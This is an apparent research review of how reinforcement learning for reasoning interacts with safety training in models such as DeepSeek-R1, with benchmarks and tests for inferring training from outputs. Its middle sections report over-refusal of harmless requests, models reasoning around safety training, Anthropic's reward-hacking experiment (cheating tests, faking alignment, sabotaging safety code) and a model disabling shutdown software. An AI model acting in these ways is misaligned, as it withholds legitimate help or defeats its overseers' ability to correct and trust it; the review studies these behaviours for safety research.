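The 27% is 0.88 × 20% plus 0.12 × 80%. The formula gives the same result. The covariance is −0.96 and the average weight is 4.19, so the change in safety is −0.96 / 4.19 ≈ −0.23, a fall of 23 percentage points.

For cases where success and safety are linked, Cho and colleagues give a second limit on the change in safety, the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the old and new probabilities. In this example, the limit is 76 percentage points. Safety that starts at 50% can't fall by more than 50 points, so the limit doesn't rule out any possible drop.

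A $\beta$ of 0.5 is also a far stronger penalty than developers use in this kind of training. Cho and colleagues set it to 0.001 or less, much as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. At 0.001, a fully optimised model would follow successful paths almost exclusively, and safety in the second row would fall to 20%. Some developers use no penalty even when they train for safety. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), for example, describes a run with no penalty that rewarded both safe responses and correct mathematics. Real training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

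### Are success and safety independent?

If the drift penalty offers so little protection, the argument depends on safety being independent of the reward. This is easy to accept for mathematics problems, because almost every response is safe whether or not it is correct. For harmful requests, Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward is zero, so training favours no response over another.

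A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of question can affect its answers to others. The formula treats each prompt separately, which is why the two points above imply that training on mathematics can't change safety at all. R1-Zero became worse at following format instructions, although its reward didn't cover them. Among Cho and colleagues' own reinforced models, the change in harmful answers on BeaverTails ranged from a 25-point fall to a 6-point rise, which the theory doesn't predict.

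It is more useful to test whether habits that earn rewards in mathematics also affect responses to harmful requests. One such habit might be treating every prompt as a problem to solve. Refusing a mathematics problem never earns the accuracy reward, so training discourages those refusals, and this could spread to harmful requests. Researchers could measure how persistently a model tries to complete each task before training, then check whether persistence is associated with both correct mathematics answers and compliance with harmful requests.

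*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) provides some evidence for such a link. It reports that, after training on harmless reasoning tasks, models can reason their way around their safety training in the trace, even when the user hasn't tried to trick them. The paper attributes this to two changes inside the models, which become more compliant in general and come to treat the request as less harmful as they reason. A small amount of training on safety reasoning largely prevented the problem and preserved reasoning ability.

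The trace also affects safety in a model that can answer with or without one. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in both modes on AttaQ, a benchmark of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. On questions about deception, the model scored 0.90 without a trace and 0.71 with one. Both modes use the same weights, so writing out the reasoning must have made the difference, although Alibaba may have given the two modes different amounts of safety training.

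Jia and colleagues found an even larger gap between the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which scored 0.35 on deception, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.91. They treat this as a difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones, but much of the gap may have existed before any reasoning training. DeepSeek built the distilled model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 63% of the BeaverTails questions in Cho and colleagues' tests.

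### When reward hacking spreads

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to cheat, which is a clear case where success and safety are linked. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment using coding tasks from its own model training. It gave a pretrained model information about ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, then used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks where those methods worked.

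The model learned to cheat, as Anthropic expected. It also began to misbehave in situations the reward didn't cover. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary preference training on chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other misbehaviour. This suggests that cheating had led to other misbehaviour because the model had learned to associate it with wrongdoing in general, and that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

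Anthropic supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it, so the experiment shows that such spreading is possible but not how common it is. R1's coding rewards also left some room for cheating because they relied partly on tests written by a language model. DeepSeek's safety tests of R1 consisted of questions with harmful or biased answers, so they would probably have missed a change that appears mainly in longer tasks.

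### Attempts to avoid the tax

By May 2026, Zhang and colleagues had described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a prevailing way to make reasoning models safe. Self-ReSET and RECAP largely avoided the tax. Other methods have tried to reduce it by changing the reward, the training examples or how the model is updated.

To test whether reinforcement itself makes the difference, Jia and colleagues trained the same distilled 7-billion-parameter model on the same prompts, once by imitating safe responses and once by reinforcement with a general preference reward model. Imitation raised its overall AttaQ score from 0.37 to 0.76 but lowered its GPQA accuracy from 49.2% to 47.5%. Reinforcement raised the AttaQ score to 0.78 and left GPQA accuracy nearly unchanged at 49.7%. Reinforcement's advantage was small because the imitated responses were of high quality. Imitating SafeChain's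 examples, by contrast, didn't improve the AttaQ score.

Another explanation for the tax is that safety examples usually come from a different model, so imitating them also changes how the trained model writes and reasons. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model rewrite each example in its own words before training on it. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered s1.1-7B's average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones lowered it only to 48.7%.

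Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model to recognise harm, so reasoning training had probably suppressed an ability the model still had. Similarly, there is evidence that reinforcement learning often draws out mathematical ability a model already has.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, had the model write its own training examples from the start. They told it that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the responses that a guard model accepted, and removed the instruction before training. They justify this with a short proof that if the guard accepts a share $\alpha$ of a model's usual responses, any set of acceptable responses must differ from the model's usual behaviour by a KL divergence of at least $-\log\alpha$. Keeping only the usual responses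 that the guard accepts achieves this minimum, which is log 4, or 1.39, if the guard accepts a quarter of them. Using another model's responses normally increases the divergence. The instruction to refuse normally does too, though Lee and colleagues argue that it often adds less than using another model would.

When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning traces from the refusals in these examples, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's average failure rate on four safety benchmarks rose from 29.5% to 44.4%. Traces can therefore support safety as well as undermine it. OpenAI's deliberative alignment is also based on the idea that reasoning can support safety.

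Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained on safety and reasoning together with GRPO and corrected the updates when the two conflicted. Let $g_s$ be the change to the weights that would most improve safety, and $g_r$ the change that would most improve reasoning. If they point in partly opposite directions, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety update:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\,g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

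Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_r$ = (1, 0) and $g_s$ = (−0.6, 0.8). The safety update would push the first weight in the wrong direction for reasoning, so the correction changes the update to (0, 0.8). Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, this prevents any loss of reasoning for very small steps and on the reasoning tasks used in training.

The table gives one main result from each of the four papers. The safety figures are the percentage of harmful requests that the model handled safely. Sun and colleagues' figure is an average that also includes scores for identifying risks in the trace. The last column gives the percentage of harmless requests the model wrongly refused.

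| | Model | Safety | Reasoning or general ability | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | R1 distilled, 7 billion | 26 → 66 | 46.3 → 49.5 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 38.3 → 96.3 | 57.8 → 48.7 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 61.8 → 90.4 | 74.5 → 77.2 | 0.8 → 2.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1 distilled, 7 billion | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 4.7 → 47.7 |

The last column shows that the version of Sun and colleagues' method with the 92.8 safety score refused almost half of the harmless requests, most of which were chosen to look risky. Training with additional harmless prompts reduced this to 22.3% but lowered the safety score by a few points. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues list a benchmark of harmless requests, so some of their gains may also come from refusing too much.

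Lee and colleagues' results show that the tax can appear in a measure other than reasoning accuracy. When they trained Qwen3-4B on DirectRefusal, its reasoning accuracy hardly changed, but it refused 32% of harmless requests, up from 0.8%. A study that measured only accuracy would have missed this increase. They trained only a small set of added weights, which may have protected the model's reasoning.

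Averages can also hide a tax. Sun and colleagues write that their method effectively eliminates it, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Safety results also depend on the choice of benchmark. One of Xie and colleagues' models had an average safety score of 98.4% across three benchmarks, yet it gave harmful answers to 40% of the BeaverTails questions.

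Reinforcement learning is also slow. On the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues' method took about 3 hours, including the time to generate examples, while GRPO took 21 hours. GRPO preserved reasoning slightly better, at 45.7% compared with 44.0%, but improved safety less. Their method assumes that the model can already refuse harmful requests, so it may not work on a model without safety training, such as R1-Zero.

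Sun and colleagues also applied their method to the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, using 15,000 prompts and 1,024 processors. On the Beyond Safe Answers benchmark, the share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of traces that correctly identified the risk rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. R1 had evidently been giving many safe answers without recognising why the request was dangerous. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The main results for this model don't include mathematics or programming, where a safety tax would matter most.

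These benchmarks mostly test single requests, and results for DeepSeek's latest model, V4.1 Flash, show why longer tasks need separate tests. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the Beijing group Fangcun AI found the model safer than earlier V4 models in several October tests. But the group also found that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a shutdown warning, and in 2% when told to allow the shutdown.

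## Tests that separate the two objectives in a model's outputs

A buyer or regulator often has to infer how a developer trained a model from its outputs alone. Six tests can help, because reinforcement learning for reasoning should affect a model's responses to certain prompts differently than preference or safety training does. The tests work best when the evaluator can compare the model with a sibling, a second model trained differently from the same base. R1 has two public siblings, R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3.

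| Test | Prompts | Measure | Reasoning reinforcement predicts | Preference or safety training predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | Mathematics problems from trivial to very hard | Tokens in the trace at each level of difficulty | Length rises steeply with difficulty | Length depends little on difficulty |
| Where the gains are | Checkable problems; writing and advice | Improvement over the base or sibling on each | Larger gains on checkable problems | Larger gains on writing and advice |
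| Matched requests | Harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar | Unsafe help and needless refusals | Few refusals of either | Many refusals of harmful requests, perhaps some of harmless ones |
| Reasoning before refusals | Harmful requests, with thinking on and off | Share of refusals whose trace weighs harm or policy; refusal rate in each mode | Few refusals; the trace works on the task | Refusals, with or without a trace depending on how the model learned them |
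| Political questions | Questions that are sensitive in the developer's country | Refusals, stock answers and empty traces | An ordinary answer | An ordinary answer, unless the question is also harmful |
| Word probabilities | The same text, given to the model and its base | Difference in next-token probabilities at each position | Scattered changes in mathematical reasoning | Changes on harmful prompts, often in the first few words |

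Both models need the same sampling settings and the same system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's Llama 2 flatly refused 38% of a set of harmless questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it. The weights were identical, but someone who didn't know about the prompt might have attributed the difference to training. Where possible, testers should also run downloaded weights, since a company's online service may add an external filter.

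### Trace length and difficulty

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model solved 61.8% of 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. To answer 1+1, it used fewer than 100.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning would produce this pattern if checking and backtracking add more correct answers on hard problems than on easy ones. Preference training does much less to encourage this variation in length, because judges mostly reward the finished answer. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long reasoning trace, averaged 711 tokens on the same problems and solved 24.7% of them.

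The comparison with 1+1 is the most striking but the least useful, because any model writes more about a competition problem than about a simple sum. A comparison between R1 and a sibling model should use the competition problems, across which R1's traces grew by a factor of about 2.6.

DeepSeek also defined difficulty by how often R1 solved each problem. This definition creates part of the link between difficulty and answer length, since a model that gets lost in a problem tends to write a lot and fail. Ranking the problems by how many human contestants solved them would avoid this. Plotting correct and incorrect answers separately also helps, because some versions of GRPO lengthen wrong answers for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

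The main confounder is imitation, because a model that has only copied another model's long traces can show the same pattern. A steep rise therefore suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning was used somewhere in the model's ancestry, but not necessarily in its own training. A shallow rise is also ambiguous, because some developers now penalise long traces. No result shows whether the model had safety training, since R1 could have produced much the same traces with or without it.

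### Gains on checkable tasks and on writing

Rewards for correct answers may explain why a model has improved far more at mathematics than at writing or giving advice, but the pattern isn't conclusive because those rewards can also improve tasks they don't cover.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems using GRPO, with a reward for correct answers, and trained another to imitate a larger Qwen model's correct solutions. They tested both on mathematics, other reasoning tasks such as science and code, and "non-reasoning" tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

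| Average score | Base model | Imitation | Reasoning reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for the reinforced model's average on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

The reinforced model gained 7.5 points on tasks outside its training, so such a gain does not by itself show that a model had preference training. CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions, accounts for 60% of the gain, with its score rising from 10.0 to 28.2. The score for following instructions rose by only 0.8 points. Base models often handle conversation badly, so part of the CoQA gain may reflect better handling of the format.

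All four non-reasoning benchmarks also have answers that a program can check. None includes prompts for stories or advice about a difficult colleague, so this test needs to add some, along with judges who don't know which model wrote which answer. In DeepSeek's checkpoints, preference win rates changed little on balance between Dev1 and Dev2 but rose steeply in the final stage, which suggests what to expect.

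A ratio of gains is a safer test than a single gain. Huan and colleagues divide a model's average relative improvement on non-reasoning tasks by its improvement on mathematics. The ratio was 29% for the model trained with reinforcement learning and −41% for the one trained by imitation. A model with substantial preference training should have a much higher ratio on writing and advice. However, the ratio becomes unstable when the mathematics gain is small. A second model trained by imitation, on solutions without long reasoning traces, had a ratio of −250%, mainly because it had improved so little at mathematics.

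### Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes

Refusals are more direct evidence of safety training if the prompts include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. XSTest contains 250 harmless questions and 200 harmful versions that differ from them as little as possible. For example, a model that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat a question about how to kill a Python process the same way as one about how to kill a person.

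Röttger and colleagues sort responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. A response is a partial refusal if, for example, it calls killing time at the airport unsafe but then suggests ways to do it. They count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if the answer is poor.

*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration. It compares five of DeepSeek's distilled models before and after fine-tuning on 15,000 traces that R1 wrote, each ending in a refusal of a harmful request. The table shows full refusals on XSTest before and after fine-tuning, and the gap in refusals between the test's harmful and harmless halves.

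| Distilled model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 35.5 → 85.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 | 17.5 → 13.5 |
| 7 billion | 35.5 → 98.0 | 8.4 → 88.8 | 27.1 → 9.2 |
| 8 billion | 24.5 → 87.0 | 6.8 → 35.6 | 17.7 → 51.4 |
| 14 billion | 24.5 → 87.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 | 19.7 → 63.4 |
| 32 billion | 26.5 → 81.0 | 4.8 → 18.8 | 21.7 → 62.2 |

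Refusals of harmful requests rose by at least 50 points in every pair, while scores on MATH-500 moved by at most 1.2 points. This pattern is expected from safety training, but not from reinforcement learning for reasoning. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and safe requests shows whether a model learned to tell them apart. The three larger models did, but the 7-billion-parameter model came to refuse nearly everything, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the extra refusals of safe prompts as "slight".

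Testing only the harmless half of a refusal benchmark would reveal little, because models with very different training get nearly the same results. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that R1 fully refused 3.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, V3 2.0% and Llama 3.3 2.4%. R1 refused 81.3% of the harmful requests in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), another benchmark of the same type. A model with no safety training would be unlikely to refuse so often, so this result fits DeepSeek's account of a safety reward in the last stage of training.

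A low refusal rate is much weaker evidence that safety training was absent. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a Qwen model fine-tuned specifically to refuse in a psychologically informed way. It refused 17.0% of XSTest's harmful requests, compared with 59.0% for the model it started from. This was probably because those requests fell outside the subjects of its new training. Counting refusals alone would also miss the safe answers with warnings that DeepSeek prefers, so a judge should decide whether each answer gives unsafe help.

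Unanswerable questions are also a useful test. Reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't answer, so a model trained this way should admit it less often. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which reasoning models were worse than others at recognising and declining unanswerable questions. If a model declines harmful requests but confidently answers impossible ones, its refusals probably come from safety training rather than general caution.

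### Safety benchmarks that rise with ability

If more capable models generally score higher on a published safety benchmark, a high score could come from either safety training or reasoning training. Comparing benchmark scores is easier than running matched prompts, but in that case we can't use the scores to tell which training was responsible.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a way to check for this:

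1. Collect the scores of many models on a range of ability benchmarks. They used 12 benchmarks and 26 chat models.
2. Combine these scores into one ability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Theirs captured 71%.
3. Rank the models by ability and by the safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed.

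| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

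The ability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test did. The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena results also affect the comparison of checkable and uncheckable tasks, since a model that reasons better may win more votes without any preference training. Ren and colleagues are less concerned about the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, where more capable models did worse. But a strong negative correlation is also a problem for separating the two kinds of training, because ability still predicts the score.

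Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations can change. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between ability and results on misalignment tests among its first 21 models, but +0.07 among 19 added later. Models of similar ability also differed in safety between developers, which suggests that the results reflected something about how each company trains its models. On the jailbreak test, however, half of the 22 models refused every request, so the test could not distinguish among those models. Scores on other agent benchmarks do rise with ability. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents that operate a computer plan safely, reports that models better at following instructions were generally safer.

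TruthfulQA scores generally track ability across models, but they can still be informative for comparing related models of equal ability. After the RealSafe training, the 32-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score rose from 64.3 to 71.9 while its MATH-500 score stayed at about 96, so a difference in mathematical ability can't explain the rise.

### Reasoning before a refusal

A model's reasoning trace may show what it considered before it refused. If the model was trained only with reinforcement learning for reasoning, its trace should treat a harmful request as another problem to solve. If it was also trained with a method like the one OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, its trace should identify the harm and the relevant policy. That model should also refuse less reliably when it can't write a trace, whereas a model that learned refusals as ready-made responses should refuse about equally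 often with or without one.

To run the test, an evaluator reads the traces of refused requests and records whether each contains reasoning about harm or policy before the decision to refuse. The evaluator then gives the model the same requests with thinking turned off, either through a setting or by closing the trace before the model writes anything in it.

A model can identify a possible harm in its reasoning and still comply with the request. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who wants to hold a large event without alerting the police. R1's trace raises the possibility that this is illegal, or that the user has a legitimate reason such as political repression, and R1 then gives the advice. They conclude that R1 identifies the risk but lacks a specification of what to do about it. R1 could have learned to identify such risks in pretraining, so only traces in which the concern leads to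 a refusal count as evidence of safety training.

Changing a model's reasoning trace gives stronger evidence of how the trace affects its output than reading the trace does. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes inserting safety guidance into the traces of several models. Refusals of XSTest's harmful requests rose by more than 40% in the models distilled from R1 but by only about 10% in Alibaba's QwQ-32B. This suggests that the content of the trace strongly affects whether the distilled models refuse.

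In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) forced an empty trace on the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and asked it 100 harmless questions that it normally answers. It refused three, including one about types of tea. An empty trace therefore rarely causes a refusal by itself, so when the model refuses a harmful request in this mode, it is probably responding to the request. Jia and colleagues provide the nearest evidence on harmful requests. They found that Qwen3-8B was safer on questions about deception without a trace than with one, so its safe behaviour evidently didn't depend on reasoning first.

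The results are harder to interpret because the written trace may not contain the considerations that produced the answer, and a forced empty trace may never have appeared in training. A fall in refusals could just as easily come from the unfamiliar input as from the loss of reasoning, so the test should also apply the same change to a sibling model.

### Politically sensitive questions

R1 avoids questions about Taiwan's history. Neither rewards for solving math problems nor a general concern about harm would make a model do this, which suggests a third objective, compliance with the rules of the country where its developer operates.

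Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected questions on 96 topics that Chinese censors had removed from the internet. They discarded questions that any of three models from OpenAI and Meta flagged as unsafe, so that ordinary safety training couldn't explain R1's behavior on the rest. Of the remaining questions, they kept the roughly 10,000 in English that R1 would not answer properly.

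R1's trace was empty in all of these cases. Outright refusals made up 2.7% of the responses, and the other 97.3% were stock answers that praised China or repeated the government's position. Searching only for phrases such as "I cannot answer" would therefore have missed nearly all of the avoidance.

Naseh and colleagues chose those questions because R1 failed to answer them, so that set doesn't measure how often R1 fails to answer. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 topics. R1 avoided all 30 on 66 topics and more than 90% on 86. It was least consistent on the Great Leap Forward, where it avoided about two thirds of the questions.

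DeepSeek-V3 avoided 13.4% of the original 10,000 questions. The selection exaggerates the difference between V3 and R1 because it left out any question that V3 avoids and R1 answers. But the two models share the same pretraining, and the difference is so large that some of it probably comes from what DeepSeek did afterward. R1's avoidance rate also varied by language, from 99.6% of the questions in Chinese to 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi, as one might expect if the relevant training used mostly Chinese and English.

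The empty traces may come from supervised fine-tuning. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus 30 stock answers about Taiwan with empty traces. The model then avoided 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its MATH-500 score was 81.2%, compared with 84.6% without the 30 examples. It also began to skip the trace on some unrelated science questions. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning can therefore produce R1's pattern, though this doesn't prove that DeepSeek used it.

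An empty trace is not a reliable sign of avoidance. Rager and colleagues examined a balanced set of 300 responses from the distilled 70-billion-parameter model. The trace was empty in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with empty traces were refusals. If the set had 150 refusals and 150 other responses, about 144 refusals and 96 other responses had empty traces. The others included brief answers to harmless questions and longer answers that followed official Chinese positions. Naseh and colleagues found almost no avoidance in the same distilled model, so the choice of questions and settings affects how much avoidance a test finds.

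R1 can also reason about a sensitive subject and then leave it out of its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares R1's traces and answers on 99 frequently censored topics. For nearly all of them, more of the sensitive keywords from the prompt appeared in the trace than in the answer. Testers should compare what the trace and the answer say instead of checking only whether the trace is empty. They should also ask the same questions about other countries, because a model that avoids all political controversy may simply be cautious.

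### Comparing word probabilities with the base model

Anyone with the weights of a model and its base can look beneath the finished text. The tester gives both models the same prompt and the same partial response, then compares the probabilities they assign to every possible next token. The KL divergence at position $k$ is

$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{trained}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

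Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<k}$ is the response up to that point, and $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose, to simplify, that a response to a harmful request can begin only with "I" (as in "I cannot") or "Sure". If the trained model gives these tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 4.5 + 0.1 × log 0.125 ≈ 1.15.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, applied this method to chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, using 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers. The chat models diverged from their base models far more in the first few tokens than in later ones. Forcing the base models to begin their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models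 can already continue a refusal, so safety training only has to make them start one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains why training tends to stop there. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives high probability to the rest of it, so training on the later tokens changes the model very little.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning also changes a model's predictions at few token positions. *Sparse but Critical*, by a team at Alibaba, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, using those versions' own answers to AIME problems. The next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in the DAPO version and more than 98% in the SimpleRL version. Even where they changed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three. Supervised fine-tuning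 changed the probabilities at many more positions.

Those few positions strongly affect accuracy. The team let the base model write the answers but substituted the SimpleRL model's choice where the two differed most. Replacing about 4% of the tokens, or 38 per response, raised accuracy from 8% to the SimpleRL model's 25%. The DAPO model scored about 44%, and matching it took 280 replacements per response, or about 8% of the tokens. Conversely, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the SimpleRL model's responses lowered its accuracy to 8%.

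These results suggest that the position of a change within a response does not, by itself, reliably show which objective produced it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning also changes responses most, on average, near the start, where the model chooses its approach, with a smaller rise at the end. A tester who attributed early changes on mathematics problems to safety training would be mistaken.

A better test uses both harmful requests and mathematics problems, and measures which words changed and where. Safety training should mainly affect responses to harmful requests, making words that open a refusal more likely. Reinforcement learning for reasoning should clearly affect answers to mathematics problems. Huan and colleagues found that it mostly shifted words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation also shifted many words irrelevant to the problem.

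Newer safety methods make the early pattern even less reliable. Sun and colleagues trained a model to reason about safety and found high divergence throughout its responses to harmful requests but little in its responses to general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the conversation before deciding whether to refuse. The effect of its safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Changes confined to the first few words therefore suggest an older kind of safety training, but a model without this pattern may still have been trained with a newer method.

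Style is another confounder. *EOPSA* (2026) analyzed safety training and found that words connected with risk, intent or a change of direction made up 29% of the positions that differed noticeably, but 48% of the total divergence. The other positions were mostly function words and stylistic choices. Adding up the divergence for each type of word is therefore more informative than counting positions. The source of the text can also skew the comparison, because a model naturally assigns higher probability to its own responses. Using a third model's text, as Qi and colleagues did, reduces this bias.

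### A worked verdict

An evaluator can combine the test results by estimating how much more likely each one is under one account of the model's training than under another. The two accounts must be mutually exclusive. For a model such as R1, they could be "reasoning reinforcement only" and "reasoning reinforcement plus safety training", but not "reasoning" and "safety", because R1 was trained for both.

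All the percentages in this example are invented. Suppose that a certain pattern on matched requests, with many refusals of harmful requests and few of harmless ones, appears in 60% of safety-trained models and 5% of reasoning-only models. If the tested model shows it, the odds change as follows:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{0.60}{0.05}=\text{old odds}\times 12$$

If the pattern appears, even odds that a model had safety training rise to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. A starting probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, rises to 75%, or 3 to 1. If the pattern is missing, the odds are multiplied by 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, so even odds fall to a probability of about 30%. The test is better at confirming safety training than at ruling it out, because 40% of safety-trained models don't show the pattern.

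The ratio of a sign's frequency with the behaviour to its frequency without it matters more than the first frequency alone. In Rager and colleagues' set, an empty trace accompanied 96% of refusals. If the set was evenly split between refusals and other responses, an empty trace also accompanied 64% of the other responses, so finding one multiplies the odds of a refusal by only 1.5.

Now suppose that 50% of safety-trained models and 10% of reasoning-only models weigh harm in their traces before refusing, a ratio of 5. The two results aren't independent within each group, because a model that refuses often has more opportunities to discuss harm before refusing. Multiplying the earlier odds of 12 to 1 by 5 would therefore give a figure that is too high, 60 to 1. The second ratio should come only from models that already show the first pattern. If 70% of those with safety training and 50% of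 those without it weigh harm in their traces, the ratio is 1.4 and the combined odds are about 17 to 1.

Real percentages would have to come from models whose training is public. To estimate a rate as low as 5%, a tester would need at least several dozen reasoning-only models, and five sizes of the same model family would provide much less evidence than five unrelated models. With fewer models, trying a range of values is more honest than relying on a single estimate. For example, if the true rate among reasoning-only models were 15% instead of 5%, the first ratio would fall from 12 to 4.

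## Why outputs alone can mislead about training

Different kinds of training often leave the same patterns in a model's outputs, so outputs alone may not show how a developer trained the model. A model may write long reasoning traces because its developer rewarded correct answers, or because its developer trained it on the outputs of another model that had learned this way. A refusal may come from the model's weights or from a separate program that withdraws the answer.

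### Reasoning learned by imitation

DeepSeek's six distilled models learned to reason only by imitating the same 800,000 samples used to train Dev3. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to raise their scores substantially, but left it out to show what distillation could do alone.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares the 32-billion-parameter distilled model with Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model of the same size by reasoning reinforcement alone:

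| % correct | Distilled, no reinforcement | Reinforcement only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.2 |

An evaluator who treated high mathematics scores as the sign that a model was trained with reinforcement learning would pick the wrong model. The distilled model learned its way of reasoning by imitating text from R1-Zero and Dev2, which had developed it through reinforcement learning.

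Weak reasoning also doesn't show that a developer skipped reinforcement learning. Early in the project, DeepSeek applied it to two models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their responses became repetitive as they grew longer.

Models can also learn to imitate other models during pretraining. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages used to train R1's base model. To check whether reinforcement learning works without such help, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The base model's release date makes it a good control, but the scores after reinforcement learning are far below R1's,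 and the experiment doesn't measure how much R1-Zero's performance depended on its pretraining text.

A distilled model can also inherit behaviour from its starting model. Five of the six distilled models began as base models, but the largest began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for preferences and safety. If the largest model refuses a harmful request, the refusal could come from Meta's training, from DeepSeek's examples or from both. Giving the same request to Meta's original model would help to distinguish these possibilities.

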